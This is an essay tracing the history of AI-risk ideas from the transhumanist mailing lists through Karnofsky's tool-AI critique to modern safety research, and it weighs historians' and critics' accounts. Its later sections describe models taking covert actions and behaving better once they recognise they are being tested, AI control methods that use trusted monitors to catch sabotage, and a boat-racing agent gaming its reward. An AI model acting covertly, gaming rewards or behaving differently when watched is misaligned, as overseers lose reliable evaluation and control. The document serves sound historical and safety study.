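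In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answered only Karnofsky's argument about tools, calling them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". He argued that a powerful planner could recommend a plan too complicated for anyone to check. Someone would still have to specify what counted as a good outcome and decide which of the plan's countless consequences to show the user, so much of the Friendly AI problem would remain. Muehlhauser added that studying tools was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job, and that a self-improving agent was only one possible design.

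Language models are partial evidence for each side. They became useful in many fields as systems that answer questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but they don't offer the transparent view of their reasoning that made his tool safe. Companies have turned them into agents by adding a fairly simple program that carries out the model's suggestions and reports the results back to it. Karnofsky was right that suggesting actions can be separated from carrying them out, but this also means that almost anyone can add the second step to a model.

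He later became much more worried. The essays in *Cold Takes on AI* explain how training by trial and error could produce AIs that deceive people and have aims of their own, and why it may be hard to measure whether an AI is safe. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's work, gave the renamed Institute $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

### What research on trained models kept and dropped

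Most safety researchers now study neural networks after companies have trained them, an order the Institute considered dangerous, but they share some of its reasons for concern. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd calls losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI "a mistake that can only be made once". He wants researchers to be confident that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend, before those systems speed up AI research.

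Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects each generation of AI to help build and align the next, and doesn't expect a proof. Errors can add up along the chain. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of aligning its successor, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60 per cent. The method is much safer if people can detect a failure and repair it before the next step.

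Researchers can now study the Institute's worry about faked benevolence by experiment. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to follow explicit rules against covert actions, such as hiding from the user that they had broken an instruction. In one model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. The 2010 paper predicted this difficulty, but the researchers could measure it because the models were still weak enough to reveal their awareness in their written reasoning.

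The clearest break with the old claim is a method called AI control. Its developers assume that a model may be working against them, and ask whether people can still use it safely if they limit its access, check its work and have a weaker but trusted model look for sabotage. At least for AIs around human level, control researchers reject Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody could restrain an AI by force, but few expect their methods to contain a superintelligence.

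### Historians and critics

*Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) places the Extropians in a longer history that begins with British socialists of the 1920s, and uses the archive of the Extropians list for the 1990s. Bell and Taillandier find that most transhumanists have expected more from changing human nature than from improving institutions, and that socialist and liberal transhumanists alike gave scientific or economic elites a vital role in choosing humanity's priorities. They also distinguish More's libertarian rejection of the state from Bostrom's support for governing technology globally through states and markets.

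The Singularity Institute's strategy fits transhumanist politics well. The institute trusted a small, exceptionally talented team more than governments, and tried to design a better mind instead of better laws. But this doesn't prove that the politics caused the strategy. Someone with quite different politics might also have trusted a few experts over a slow-moving parliament if they expected a superintelligence to appear overnight.

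Gleiberman goes further, accusing effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, of being "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists protected their project from criticism by admitting its dangers in advance, while continuing to promote the same technologies. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists to emphasise safety and accept government action. She also quotes the Institute's appeal from the same year: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?"

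She has good evidence that the same people and goals persisted, but weaker evidence of motive. Yudkowsky published "Creating Friendly AI" in June 2001, before Hughes gave his advice. Karnofsky's critique is also hard to reconcile with a Trojan horse. In 2012 one of the most prominent organisations in effective altruism publicly refused to recommend the Institute, and it changed its mind only after years of argument.

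In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the race to build general AI grew out of seven related ideologies, including transhumanism, extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. Rather than general AI, they want developers to build systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test, which is fairly close to Karnofsky's preference for tools. Eli Sennesh and Hughes had already objected in 2023 that the acronym lumps together people with opposed politics.

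Some of the earlier figures did have connections to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist. But a paper about a program that rewrites its own code doesn't depend on any belief about human heredity. Gebru and Torres are more convincing about the overlapping membership than about why companies spend so much on AI, since Google and Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons.

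*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), posted online in February 2026, criticises the influence of science fiction on AI speculation. Grba objects that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously plausible without explaining how it would emerge. He also sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. The first objection has some force, because Bostrom described possible routes to superintelligence but no working design. The second misses Bostrom's argument, in which an AI seeks power as a means to whatever goal it has. Grba also argues that the focus on distant dangers distracts people from flawed AI systems that already cause harm. That would be a reason to spend money and attention differently even if the distant dangers were real.

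### Other routes to the same worry

An idea that began on a transhumanist mailing list may still be true, but its history affects how strongly agreement counts as evidence for it. If a hundred people are worried because they all read *Superintelligence*, their agreement adds little to the support the book already gives. Their agreement would be much better evidence if they had each reached the idea separately.

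Some people reached parts of the claim independently. In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene, and concluded that their users must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He stated both the problem of speed and the need to get the goals right at the start, forty years before "Creating Friendly AI" and without invoking superintelligence or nanotechnology. Good was a source of the claim rather than an independent case, because Vinge quoted him and members of the lists read Vinge. The chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* finds older versions of the fear in Mary Shelley and Samuel Butler, although novelists' fears are weak evidence about machines.

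Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, became concerned about AI risk partly independently of the transhumanists. The textbook's first edition, published in 1995, already included the question of what would happen if AI research succeeded. But the 2010 edition discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, and Bostrom thanks Russell in his acknowledgements, so Russell's later work draws on both his own earlier thinking and theirs.

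Machine-learning researchers have also met the problem of wrong goals in practice. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while crashing and catching fire, and it scored more than human players without finishing the race. Researchers could worry about this without having read the Extropians. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, gave another reason to worry, which was that thousands of copies of a digital model can share whatever each one learns.

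The general worry about machines with the wrong goals is therefore common to the lists and other sources. The lists' influence is much clearer in the idea that the first superintelligence would be unstoppable and would settle everyone's future, and in the institutions and investors that spread it. Neither Wiener nor the boat race supports that idea. *Timeline of AI safety* calls 2000 to 2012 a period of "close connections with transhumanism", but those connections matter less for later developments. According to the handbook chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, the movement went from niche to mainstream only in the 2020s, after generative AI had become popular and members of the movement were working with leading laboratories and policymakers.
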